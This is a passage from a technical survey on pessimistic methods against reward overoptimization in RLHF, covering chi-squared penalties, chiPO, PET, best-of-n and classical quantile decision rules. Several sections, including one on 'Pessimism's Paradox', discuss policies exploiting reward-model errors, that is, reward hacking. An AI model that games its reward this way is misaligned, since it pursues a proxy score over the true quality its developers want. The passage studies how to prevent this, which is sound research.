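Suppose 1,000 people rate a joke, and half give it 1 and half give it 0. Its average rating is 0.5 with a standard error of only 0.016, so the average is known precisely. Its 5% quantile is 0, and more ratings will not raise it. Now suppose the policy finds a kind of answer unlike anything in the data. The quantile model might extrapolate a median of 0.9 and a 5% quantile of 0.85, since nothing in its training makes it predict a wider spread for unfamiliar responses. A rule that favors responses with a high 5% quantile would then choose this answer, even though a pessimistic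 learner should be cautious about unfamiliar responses.

Penalizing disagreement makes a policy avoid answers that some people dislike. That can be a reasonable goal, and Dorka defends it by arguing that even occasional bad answers drive users away. But the penalty reflects a judgement about whose low ratings matter, and it reduces average approval if the divisive answer really has the higher average. It also doesn't correct the upward bias that comes from choosing the highest estimate.

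The learned spread also reflects limits in the model's features, not only disagreement. When two answers of different quality have nearly the same features, the model treats the difference in their ratings as randomness. Better features would remove that part of the spread. Training on conflicting ratings of the same answer would isolate real disagreement, but Dorka leaves this to future work.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also predicts a distribution for each response, but penalizes the reward r with a separate uncertainty term u, giving r − λu. It computes u by comparing the response's predicted distribution with those of the policy's recent responses. The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. However, the recent responses stand in for the training data, so as the policy drifts, responses unlike that data may be treated as familiar.

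### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In online reinforcement learning, some systems explore by training a network to predict the features of what they encounter and seeking out places where its predictions fail. Researchers call this curiosity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign and penalize prediction error when choosing among n responses. Their method, caution, works as follows:

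1. Freeze the reward model and take the output of one of its inner layers, T(x, y), as the target.
2. Sample ordinary responses from the language model to a set of training prompts. These need no ratings or correct answers.
3. Train a second network, P, to predict the target on these responses by minimizing the squared distance between P(x, y) and T(x, y).
4. For a new prompt, draw n responses and return the one with the highest value of r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

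The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter language model answered questions with known answers, and the predictor trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

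| Selection by | GSM8K: best / final | MATH-500: best / final | BigBench-Hard: best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two tasks the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. Yu, Wu and Block attribute this to the reward model failing on problems unlike its training data. On these tasks the penalty was more useful than the reward estimate it was meant to correct, which suggests that it works as a separate preference for typical answers.

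Formatting probably explains some of the penalty's benefit. Credit depended on giving the right answer, and the prompt asked for it in a particular format. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 responses was a long, wrong answer that lacked this format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out.

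In the tests, λ was the mixing weight between the normalized reward and the normalized penalty, from 0 for reward alone to 1 for penalty alone. On GSM8K with n = 512, accuracy rose from 72.5% at λ = 0.2 to 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network reduced accuracy at λ = 0.8 to 74.9%.

Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but they were slightly less accurate when used to choose answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the predictor's design as well as on the data. The penalty also isn't measured in units of reward and has no probability attached.

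### What the caution theorem assumes

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and its true reward is a weighted sum of familiar features. The learned reward has the correct weights on those features but adds spurious weights on unfamiliar ones. The predictor, either linear or a simple two-layer network, trains on data containing only familiar features until it predicts them perfectly. Its remaining error therefore measures how much of a response is unfamiliar.

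With a suitable penalty, the expected gap in true reward between the cautious choice and the best of n responses stays below a constant. The best response's reward grows like √(2 log n), so the share lost to this gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n loses a fixed share, which is 29% if the true and spurious parts of the learned score have equal variance.

Under these assumptions, penalizing unfamiliar features can't do harm, because those features never improve the true reward. An unusual but better answer can't occur in this setting. Ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving, as in the earlier example of a proxy with normally distributed noise, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

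The predictor's training also differs between the theorem and the experiments. In the theorem, the predictor's training data contain no unfamiliar features, although the language model's responses do. In the experiments, the predictor trained on the language model's responses. If those responses contain the features that the reward model misjudges, the predictor can learn these features, and the penalty on them will shrink.

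### Calibration on the responses that optimization finds

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian last layers on calibration. Each method gives a lower and an upper bound for every reward, which imply bounds on the chance that one response beats another. If two responses have reward ranges of 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.5 to 1.5, the first should win between 50% and 88% of the time. If it wins less than half of such comparisons, the lower bound on its chance of winning was too high.

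Extremely wide bounds would never fail this test, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often a method is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that many would have done better starting from a model already tuned to judge responses. *RewardUQ*'s measures use a fixed set of comparisons, though, and good calibration on those doesn't guarantee good calibration on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

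Pan and colleagues use conformal prediction to give a quantile reward model a formal guarantee. The method widens the model's intervals until they contain a chosen share of held-out ratings, such as 90%. Responses with wide intervals then have less influence on policy training. The guarantee requires new responses to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all came from the same source. Policy training breaks this condition because it changes the responses to raise their scores.

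Choosing among responses invalidates the lower bound's guarantee even if the policy never changes. If each response's bound independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 100 bounds fails is 99.4%, and choosing the response with the highest bound favors bounds that are too high. The bandit rule avoids this by dividing the accepted chance of failure among all the arms. A confidence region for the last-layer weights also avoids it, because the bounds hold for every response at once if the region contains the true weights. However, this requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the model's features.

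The most direct evidence on optimized responses is Zhang and colleagues' gold-model test, in which their uncertainty measure rose along with the proxy's error. This shows that the measure can signal overoptimization, but not that its values are the right size. They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that infers uncertainty from similarity to training examples. On summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu, Wu and Block report how often an optimized response's true reward falls below its lower bound.

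## Does staying close to the starting model already count as pessimism?

Most developers who use RLHF don't estimate the reward model's uncertainty. They rely on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model. If the annotators compared responses from that model, the policy mostly writes responses like those in the reward model's training data. Whether the penalty amounts to pessimism depends on how large it is relative to the errors the reward model might make.

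### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximizes the average reward score minus β times the KL divergence has a closed form. If r̂(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from this one.

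Suppose the reference model gives one unusual response with probability 1 in 1,000. The reward model scores that response 1 and every other response 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the unusual response 13% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 96% of the time, so halving β makes most of the policy's responses depend on one score that may be mistaken. Paes and colleagues show that the gap in true reward between a policy trained on a proxy and one trained on the true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β.

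The KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model. Rarity roughly indicates uncertainty, because rare responses tend to have few comparisons. But the penalty is the same after 100 comparisons as after a million, unless the developer changes β. It also doesn't use information from comparisons of other responses, although that information allowed pessimistic maximum likelihood to find the best response in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem. A KL penalty can therefore be too small for an unreliable score and too large for a reliable one.

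### How much a rare response should cost

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows too slowly as responses become rarer under the reference model. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error, ε, is 0.01 over the reference model's responses. A response that the reference model gives with probability q contributes q times its squared error to the mean squared error, so the reward model could overrate it by as much as 0.01/√q. The table compares this possible error with two penalties for a policy that always gives the response.

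| Probability under the reference model | Largest possible overestimate | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 4,999.5 |

The possible error is ten times larger for the rarer response, but the KL divergence only doubles. A KL penalty needs a β of about 0.11 to offset an overestimate of 1 on the rarer response. With that β, the penalty subtracts 0.5 for the more common response, which is five times the largest possible overestimate for that response.

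The chi-squared divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of CQL, is (C − 1)/2. Here C is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, averaged over the policy's responses. It measures coverage in the same way as single-policy concentrability, but with the average ratio instead of the largest. For any policy,

average error of the reward score ≤ ε√C ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

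The chi-squared penalty plus a constant is therefore at least as large as the possible error. Subtracting both from a policy's average score gives a lower bound on its true reward, so maximizing the penalized score is pessimism in the sense used for bandits. The constant is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

The best policy under this penalty also has a closed form:

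π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max( 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ(x))/β )

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a response now rises in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. For the unusual response, it is 0.6% with β = 0.1 and 1.1% with β = 0.05, compared with 13% and 96% under the KL penalty.

This caution can also lower the reward, because the chi-squared penalty, too, depends only on rarity. If the unusual response really is worth 1, the policy with β = 0.1 gets an average reward of about 0.50 when it could have gotten 1.

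### A small change to DPO

DPO uses the KL formula in reverse, by fitting the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), to the comparisons. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces the logarithm with

ratio + log(ratio)

The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. The logarithm is needed because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the learner then can't recover that response's reward from the policy. χPO also limits the size of the difference in implied reward between two responses.

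Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. When the dataset has 100 comparisons, the reference model gives an ordinary response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a poor response the rest of the time. The ordinary response is worth 0.5, the poor one 0, one rare response 1, and the other rare response 0. In about 13% of datasets neither rare response appears, so the learner can't tell from the data which of the two is better and may guess wrong.

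When the rare response is worthless, the KL policy with β = 0.1 gives it 60% of the time and earns 0.30 less reward than the ordinary response would. With the same β, the χPO policy gives it 3% of the time and loses 0.03. Tuning β for each policy narrows the gap. The KL policy then loses 0.08, at a β of about 0.22, and the χPO policy loses 0.02. The stronger claim that no β gives a KL penalty a comparable guarantee depends on a more elaborate example in the paper's appendix.

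The general theorem for χPO bounds the loss relative to any comparison policy at order √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons. Reaching this rate requires choosing β to suit that policy's C, which a developer doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C gives a bound of order C/√n. Both bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with a baseline, and the table shows average win rates over three training runs.

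| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty. The same β keeps χPO closer to the reference model than DPO, so the rows don't compare penalties of equal strength. The results show that χPO is much less sensitive than DPO to a bad choice of settings, but they don't show that its best policy is better.

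### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, and only a small n protects it against reward errors. In tests on safety and summarization, Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL distance, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But a method that is good at raising the score is also good at finding the reward model's mistakes. If the unusual response scores highest, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 samples and almost always with 10,000.

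Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this for a single prompt and a fixed reward model. They prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below ε√C. For best-of-n, the loss is at most of the order of

C/n + ε√n

apart from the reward range and a logarithm. The first term shrinks as the chance of drawing a good response rises. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference model. Even with the best n, the guarantee shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and the paper shows that best-of-n can't do better in general. If ε is 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring the other factors. Best-of-n does match the optimal rate, up to a logarithm, when the largest probability ratio is about as small as the average one.

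Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the chi-squared policy without training it:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses. This quantity is each response's weight.
3. Divide each weight by the largest weight that any score could produce.
4. Go through a set of N sampled responses, accepting each with probability equal to the result, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more sample.

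With β = 0.1, the unusual response has a weight of about 6, so the method returns it about 0.6% of the time regardless of how many samples it draws. The number of samples, N, now affects only how accurately the method reproduces the chi-squared policy, while β controls the pessimism. With a suitable β, the loss is at most on the order of ε√C, which is the best possible order. For any fixed β, the loss also stays bounded as N grows.

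When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the method needs on the order of 1/β samples, times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL policy in the same way can require e^(1/β) samples. For β = 0.1, 1/β is 10 and e^(1/β) is about 22,000.

The experiments used math and chemistry questions with known answers, so accuracy measured true quality. The table shows the improvement over the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples.

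| Reward model | Inference-time pessimism (%) | Best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, it had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of 12 cases, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favored pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but fixed best-of-n at a sample size where overoptimization is likely. They suggest that best-of-n did well because each answer was either right or wrong. The best policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, which makes the largest and average ratios equal. Grading whole proofs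 might show a bigger difference, but they didn't test this.

### Supervised training as a worst-case reward

A learner can also look for the worst reward function that still fits the comparisons, as Zhan and colleagues proposed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way to do this without training two networks against each other. Their starting point is to choose the policy π that maximizes the lowest value, over reward functions r, of

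average r of π's responses − average r of baseline responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + w × (loss of r on the comparisons)

The last term keeps the worst-case reward consistent with the data, and w sets how strictly. The baseline could be the responses that annotators preferred.

The simplification begins by reversing the order, so that the learner chooses the reward function first and the policy second. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is then the closed-form one, and its average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z. The reward function can also be written in terms of that policy, as β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. When the baseline's average reward is subtracted, the two β log Z terms cancel. What remains to minimize is

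w × (DPO loss) − β × average log-probability of the baseline responses

apart from a constant. The second term is the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Making the policy imitate the baseline therefore has the same effect as lowering the rewards of its other responses as far as the comparisons allow.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the best is preferred to the second. A policy trained with DPO can reduce its loss to zero by never giving the second response, however it divides probability between the other two, so it may give the third response half the time. Adding the imitation term prevents this, and the policy always gives the best response.

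Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case method competes with any policy that the comparisons cover well. They also report that the simplified version, RPO, did better than DPO on standard tests with two chat models.

Huang and colleagues (2024) object that guarantees for this simplified objective need a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. Their four-response example shows why the condition matters. The two possible reward functions fit the comparisons equally well and give the same imitation loss, so the learner may choose the wrong one. If the average of the two were also a candidate, it would fit just as well and have a lower imitation loss. The learner would then choose the average, under which neither rare response looks better than the ordinary one. But a neural network may not be able to represent such averages.

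### Training without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a separate reward model and remove the KL term. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimize

average r of best-of-n responses − average r of reference responses + w × (loss of r on the comparisons)

Best-of-n picks the response that the current reward model scores highest. No other best-of-n policy with the same n and starting model has a higher average score under that reward model, so PET doesn't need to train a policy as an opponent. At each step, PET draws 64 responses to a prompt and lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a reference response, while still fitting the reward model to the comparisons. A response keeps a high score only if lowering it would make the reward model fit the comparisons noticeably worse.

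PET was tested on Reddit summaries, using a policy and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged the results against summaries written by people. With best-of-64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The experiments also included policies trained with PPO, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL distance (nats) |
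|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO produced a very bad policy with the ordinary reward model and a good one with PET's. This is strong evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. It doesn't show that PET improves on the usual method, because PET's 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% that PPO reached with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

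PET did better at continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, where the researchers knew the true reward. It scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, 93.5 for RPO, 92.8 for χPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. On the summaries, RPO beat the human versions in 34.0% of comparisons and DPO in 38.8%, although Liu and colleagues had found RPO better than DPO in their own tests. The results have no error bars and cover only small models.

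PET's best summarization policy is also evidence that distance and quality are only loosely related. Its KL distance of 114 nats means that C, the average probability ratio, is at least e^114, or about 10^49. The chi-squared guarantees give no useful bound for such a policy, and PET's own theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem applies to best-of-n, not PPO. Yet the policy wrote summaries about as good as those of a policy 9 nats away. Theory based on features could explain this if the distant responses resemble the compared ones in the ways that matter for reward.

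A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favored long responses and that PET largely removed this bias. A KL penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, so it can only limit how far the policy exploits such a bias.

### When the plain estimate is enough

Some theorists argue that learning with a KL penalty needs no further pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that fits a reward model and uses the best policy for it under a KL penalty, without any confidence bound. They judge the policy by

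average true reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

so the KL divergence counts as a real cost and not only as a safeguard during training.

With this target, the best policy for any reward function between 0 and 1 keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's. Data from the reference model therefore cover all the candidate policies to some extent, and none of them can put all its probability on a response that the reference model almost never gives.

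Reward errors also do less harm. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, β is 1, and the estimated difference between their rewards is wrong by 0.1. The learner gives one response 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the target by only 0.00125. If the error were half as large, the loss would be a quarter as large. The squared error of the reward estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the loss shrinks at that rate too, rather than as 1/√n.

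Wu and colleagues prove that this learner comes within ε of the best policy with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, and that the data need to cover only one good policy. This rate matches the best earlier ones, which relied on pessimism. In their simulations, the simple learner did about as well as the more complicated ones. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) continues this line of work.

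The target doesn't count the reward a policy gives up by staying close to the reference model. Suppose the unusual response from the earlier example has a true reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the policy that gives this response 13% of the time is optimal under the target, so its measured loss is zero. But its average true reward is 0.56, while always giving the unusual response would earn 1.

A smaller β reduces this shortfall but weakens the theory. The best policy under the target can get up to β log(1,000), or 6.9β, less reward than a policy that always gives the unusual response. Keeping the shortfall below 0.1 requires a β of about 0.014. The ratio e^(1/β) is then about 10^30, so coverage of all the candidates means very little. The same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning. Their result is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to stay near the reference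 model for its own sake, for example to preserve its general abilities.

The choice of target also explains an apparent contradiction between two results on preferences that no reward function can describe, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that coverage of a single good policy is not enough for such preferences, while Wu and colleagues prove that it is. Huang and colleagues require the learned policy to do well against any opponent. Wu and colleagues also penalize the opponent for moving away from the reference model, so poorly covered opponents matter less.

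### Conservative training before online training

A policy trained cautiously on fixed data may later continue training online, with a reward model scoring its new responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that more caution in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. The experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each version then trained on GSM8K problems to raise its average score from three reward models, with the share of correct answers as the measure of true performance.

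The paper measures hacking as the reward score minus the accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and adds up this difference over the parts of training where it is positive. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The proposed explanation is that a larger β makes responses less varied, which leaves the policy fewer ways to improve and leads it to exploit disagreement among the reward models.

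The evidence for this is weak. Three totals would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation means little, and the paper gives no error bars. The penalty in the online stage also got stronger as β rose, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

The measure of hacking is unreliable too. The difference was negative for most of training, and those periods don't count toward the total. With the smallest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which could happen if the starting accuracy was zero and the calculation divided by a tiny constant.

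The measurements give the explanation little support. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's output is, was nearly identical across the three policies before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The policy with the largest β then became slightly more varied, not less. Its responses were also closer than the other policies' to the reward models' training data, although the paper concludes that caution pushes responses away from that data. The paper also claims to prove that entropy falls as β rises, but its derivation shows the opposite.

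Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, so the hypothesis may deserve a larger test with the online penalty held fixed. CQL's drop in performance at the start of online training is better evidence of harm from pessimism, but the drop came from values that were too low, not from an exploited reward model.

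## What do these methods add to classical lower-quantile decision rules?

Economists and engineers ranked options by a low quantile decades before offline reinforcement learning existed. An investor might compare portfolios by their 5% quantile, the return that each one falls to or below in the worst 5% of cases. A lower confidence bound also has a stated probability, and it can have exactly the same formula as a low quantile. But it protects against errors in the estimated odds, rather than against bad luck when the odds are known, as the older rules mostly do.

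### Safety first

A. D. Roy's rule, from "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (Econometrica, 1952), picks the portfolio least likely to fall below a disaster threshold, as *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) summarizes it. Kataoka's 1963 criterion fixes the probability instead and maximizes the threshold. If the investor accepts a 5% chance of a bad result, for example, the criterion picks the portfolio with the highest 5% quantile.

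A chance constraint excludes options that are too likely to fail, and the planner then chooses the remaining option with the highest average. Ishii, Nishida and Nanbu (1978), in *A Generalized Chance Constraint Programming Problem*, credit Charnes and Cooper with introducing such constraints into mathematical programming. They study a version in which the planner also chooses the probability level.

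These rules can disagree even when returns are normally distributed. Suppose an investor regards any return below −2% as a disaster and has three choices:

| Investment | Mean return (%) | Standard deviation | Chance of a return below −2% | 5% quantile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.36 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.02% | 1.71 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 4.8% | −1.87 |

Roy's rule picks A and Kataoka's picks B. An investor who wants the highest mean with at most a 5% chance of disaster picks C.

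Geoffrion's *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria* (1967) gives an algorithm for maximizing a low quantile, or the probability of reaching a target, in linear programs with normally distributed payoffs. It also shows how much expected payoff the planner gives up for each gain in safety. The method assumes that the planner knows the distribution, so it does not account for estimation error.

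### Quantiles as a theory of choice

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, looked for reasonable rules that depend only on the order of outcomes, not the distances between them. One such rule maximizes a fixed quantile of utility, such as the median. Another maximizes the probability that utility exceeds a fixed critical value. This second rule is close to Roy's, and Manski traces it back at least to Cramér in 1930.

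Rankings by the mean depend on the distances between outcomes. A 50% chance of 10, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 5, so it beats a sure 4. Taking the square roots of the outcomes changes the means to 1.58 and 2, so the sure option wins. Any given quantile ranks the two options the same way on both scales. A lower confidence bound on a mean reward depends on the scale, as the mean does. In RLHF, that scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the frequency of annotators' choices into distances between rewards.

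Quantile rules can fail to separate a better option from a worse one, which Manski calls a weakness. Suppose one option yields 1 with probability 90%, another yields 100 with the same probability, and both otherwise yield nothing. Their 5% quantiles are both 0, so the rule ranks them equally, although the second option is never worse and usually far better. Manski suggests breaking such ties by comparing further quantiles in a fixed order.

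The other rule must also use the same critical value for every comparison. Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) shows that a person who always chooses the option more likely to leave them better off can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose A always pays 2, B pays 1 with probability 60% and otherwise 5, and C pays 3 with probability 60% and otherwise nothing. If the results are independent, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

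Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives axioms satisfied only by people who behave as if they maximize some quantile τ of their beliefs about outcomes. A τ of 0 means judging each option by its worst possible outcome, and a τ of 1 by its best. Values in between measure how much downside risk a person tolerates. Rostek recommends such rules for outcomes that have an order but no natural distances, such as grades, and for data with extreme values that would distort a mean. The rules ignore distances, so they are unsuitable when the spread of outcomes matters.

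*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) objects that a quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. For example, the 5% quantile stays the same if a loss beyond it grows from 10 to 10,000. The usual remedy is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that CVaR is also a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions. For the worst 5%, an adversary may make any state of the world up to 20 times as likely as it is under the original distribution. The adversary lowers the average most by putting all the probability on the worst 5% of states, and the resulting average is the CVaR. Replacing the fixed limit of 20 with a KL penalty gives the entropic formula for reward ensembles.

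### The same formula for a different quantity

Suppose a learner has seen some records and believes that an action's true mean follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A Bayesian calls this updated belief the posterior. Its low quantile is

m − z·s

with z = 1.645 for the 5% quantile. This is an estimate minus a penalty, the same form as a lower confidence bound. Kataoka's criterion gives the same formula for a normally distributed return, but s is then the standard deviation of the return itself.

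The difference grows with the amount of data. The table assumes rewards with a variance of 1 and almost no prior information:

| Records | 5% quantile of the next reward | 5% quantile of the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m − 2.33 | m − 1.64 |
| 100 | m − 1.65 | m − 0.16 |
| 10,000 | m − 1.64 | m − 0.016 |

The penalty on the mean vanishes as records accumulate, but the penalty on the next reward levels off.

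The two penalties can therefore lead to opposite choices. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. The second action's 5% quantile is 0, so a person who maximizes that quantile chooses the first action, even with unlimited data. A pessimistic learner with 1,000 records of the second action averaging 0.9 subtracts a Hoeffding penalty of 0.047 and gets a lower bound of 0.853, so it chooses the second action. With the same average, 14 records would be enough for it to make that choice.

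A pessimistic policy can thus have a 10% chance of failing, provided the data document that chance well. This is reasonable if only the average reward matters, but a hospital or an investor that cannot survive one failure needs a rule that considers the possible outcomes and not just their average, or a reward that penalizes failure heavily enough.

The choice also depends on whether the quantile describes one play or the total over many plays. Over 100 independent plays, the sure action pays 50, while the gamble's total has a 5% quantile of 85. A quantile rule therefore selects the gamble when applied to the total, but the sure action when applied to one play. Samuelson proves that a person who maximizes expected utility and would never take a particular favorable bet once should not accept a long series of those bets either.

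A learner can guard against both kinds of uncertainty by computing a lower confidence bound on an outcome quantile. One simple bound is the lowest reward on record. With 59 independent records, there is a 95% chance that the lowest reward is at or below the true 5% quantile, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With fewer records, the chance falls below 95%, so this method cannot give a 95% bound. It therefore needs more data than the 14 records that justified the gamble by its mean.

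### Maximin and confidence sets

Pessimistic methods that take the minimum over a confidence set resemble Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. Rostek treats maximin as the lowest quantile and notes the usual complaint that a person who followed it would never invest or drive. Rostek also lists Roy's rule as a form of maximin, although Roy's rule uses the probability of disaster and maximin uses only whether disaster is possible.

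Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) takes the worst case over probability distributions, while still averaging over the outcomes within each one. The decision maker considers several distributions possible, computes each option's expected utility under every one, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

The gamble shows how close this is to pessimism. With 1,000 records averaging 0.9, the confidence interval for the chance of winning is 85.3% to 94.7%:

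| Rule | Value of the gamble | Choice against a sure 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over outcomes | 0 | sure 0.5 |
| 5% quantile of outcomes | 0 | sure 0.5 |
| Maxmin expected utility over the interval | 0.853 | gamble |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.853 | gamble |

The last two rules agree because the confidence interval supplies the set of distributions. A confidence set has a stated probability of containing the true distribution, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set represents what a person considers possible and needs no such probability.

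A worst case over a set can still be much lower than a quantile. Suppose the posterior for d unknown rewards is normal, and a policy's value is a weighted sum of them. The 5% quantile of that value is 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The worst case over the smallest set that contains all d rewards with 95% probability is 4.28 standard deviations below the mean for ten rewards and 11.15 for 100. Subtracting more gives a bound that holds for every weighted sum at once, and so for every policy, but the learner may need it to hold for far fewer policies.

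### The percentile criterion for uncertain decision processes

Operations researchers applied quantiles to estimation error well before the recent work on offline reinforcement learning. *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) separates inherent uncertainty, such as what one customer will buy, from parameter uncertainty about the average over all customers. Its example is a women's clothing retailer that must decide which of its 1.7 million customers to send catalogs. Mannor and colleagues grouped customers into 64 states by how recently, how often and how much they had bought, and drew 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each. The estimated value still varied between subsamples with a standard deviation of $2.

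Mannor also recognized that choosing the policy with the highest estimated value adds an upward bias to that estimate. A company can measure this bias by choosing a policy using part of its data, evaluating it on the rest, and comparing the two estimates.

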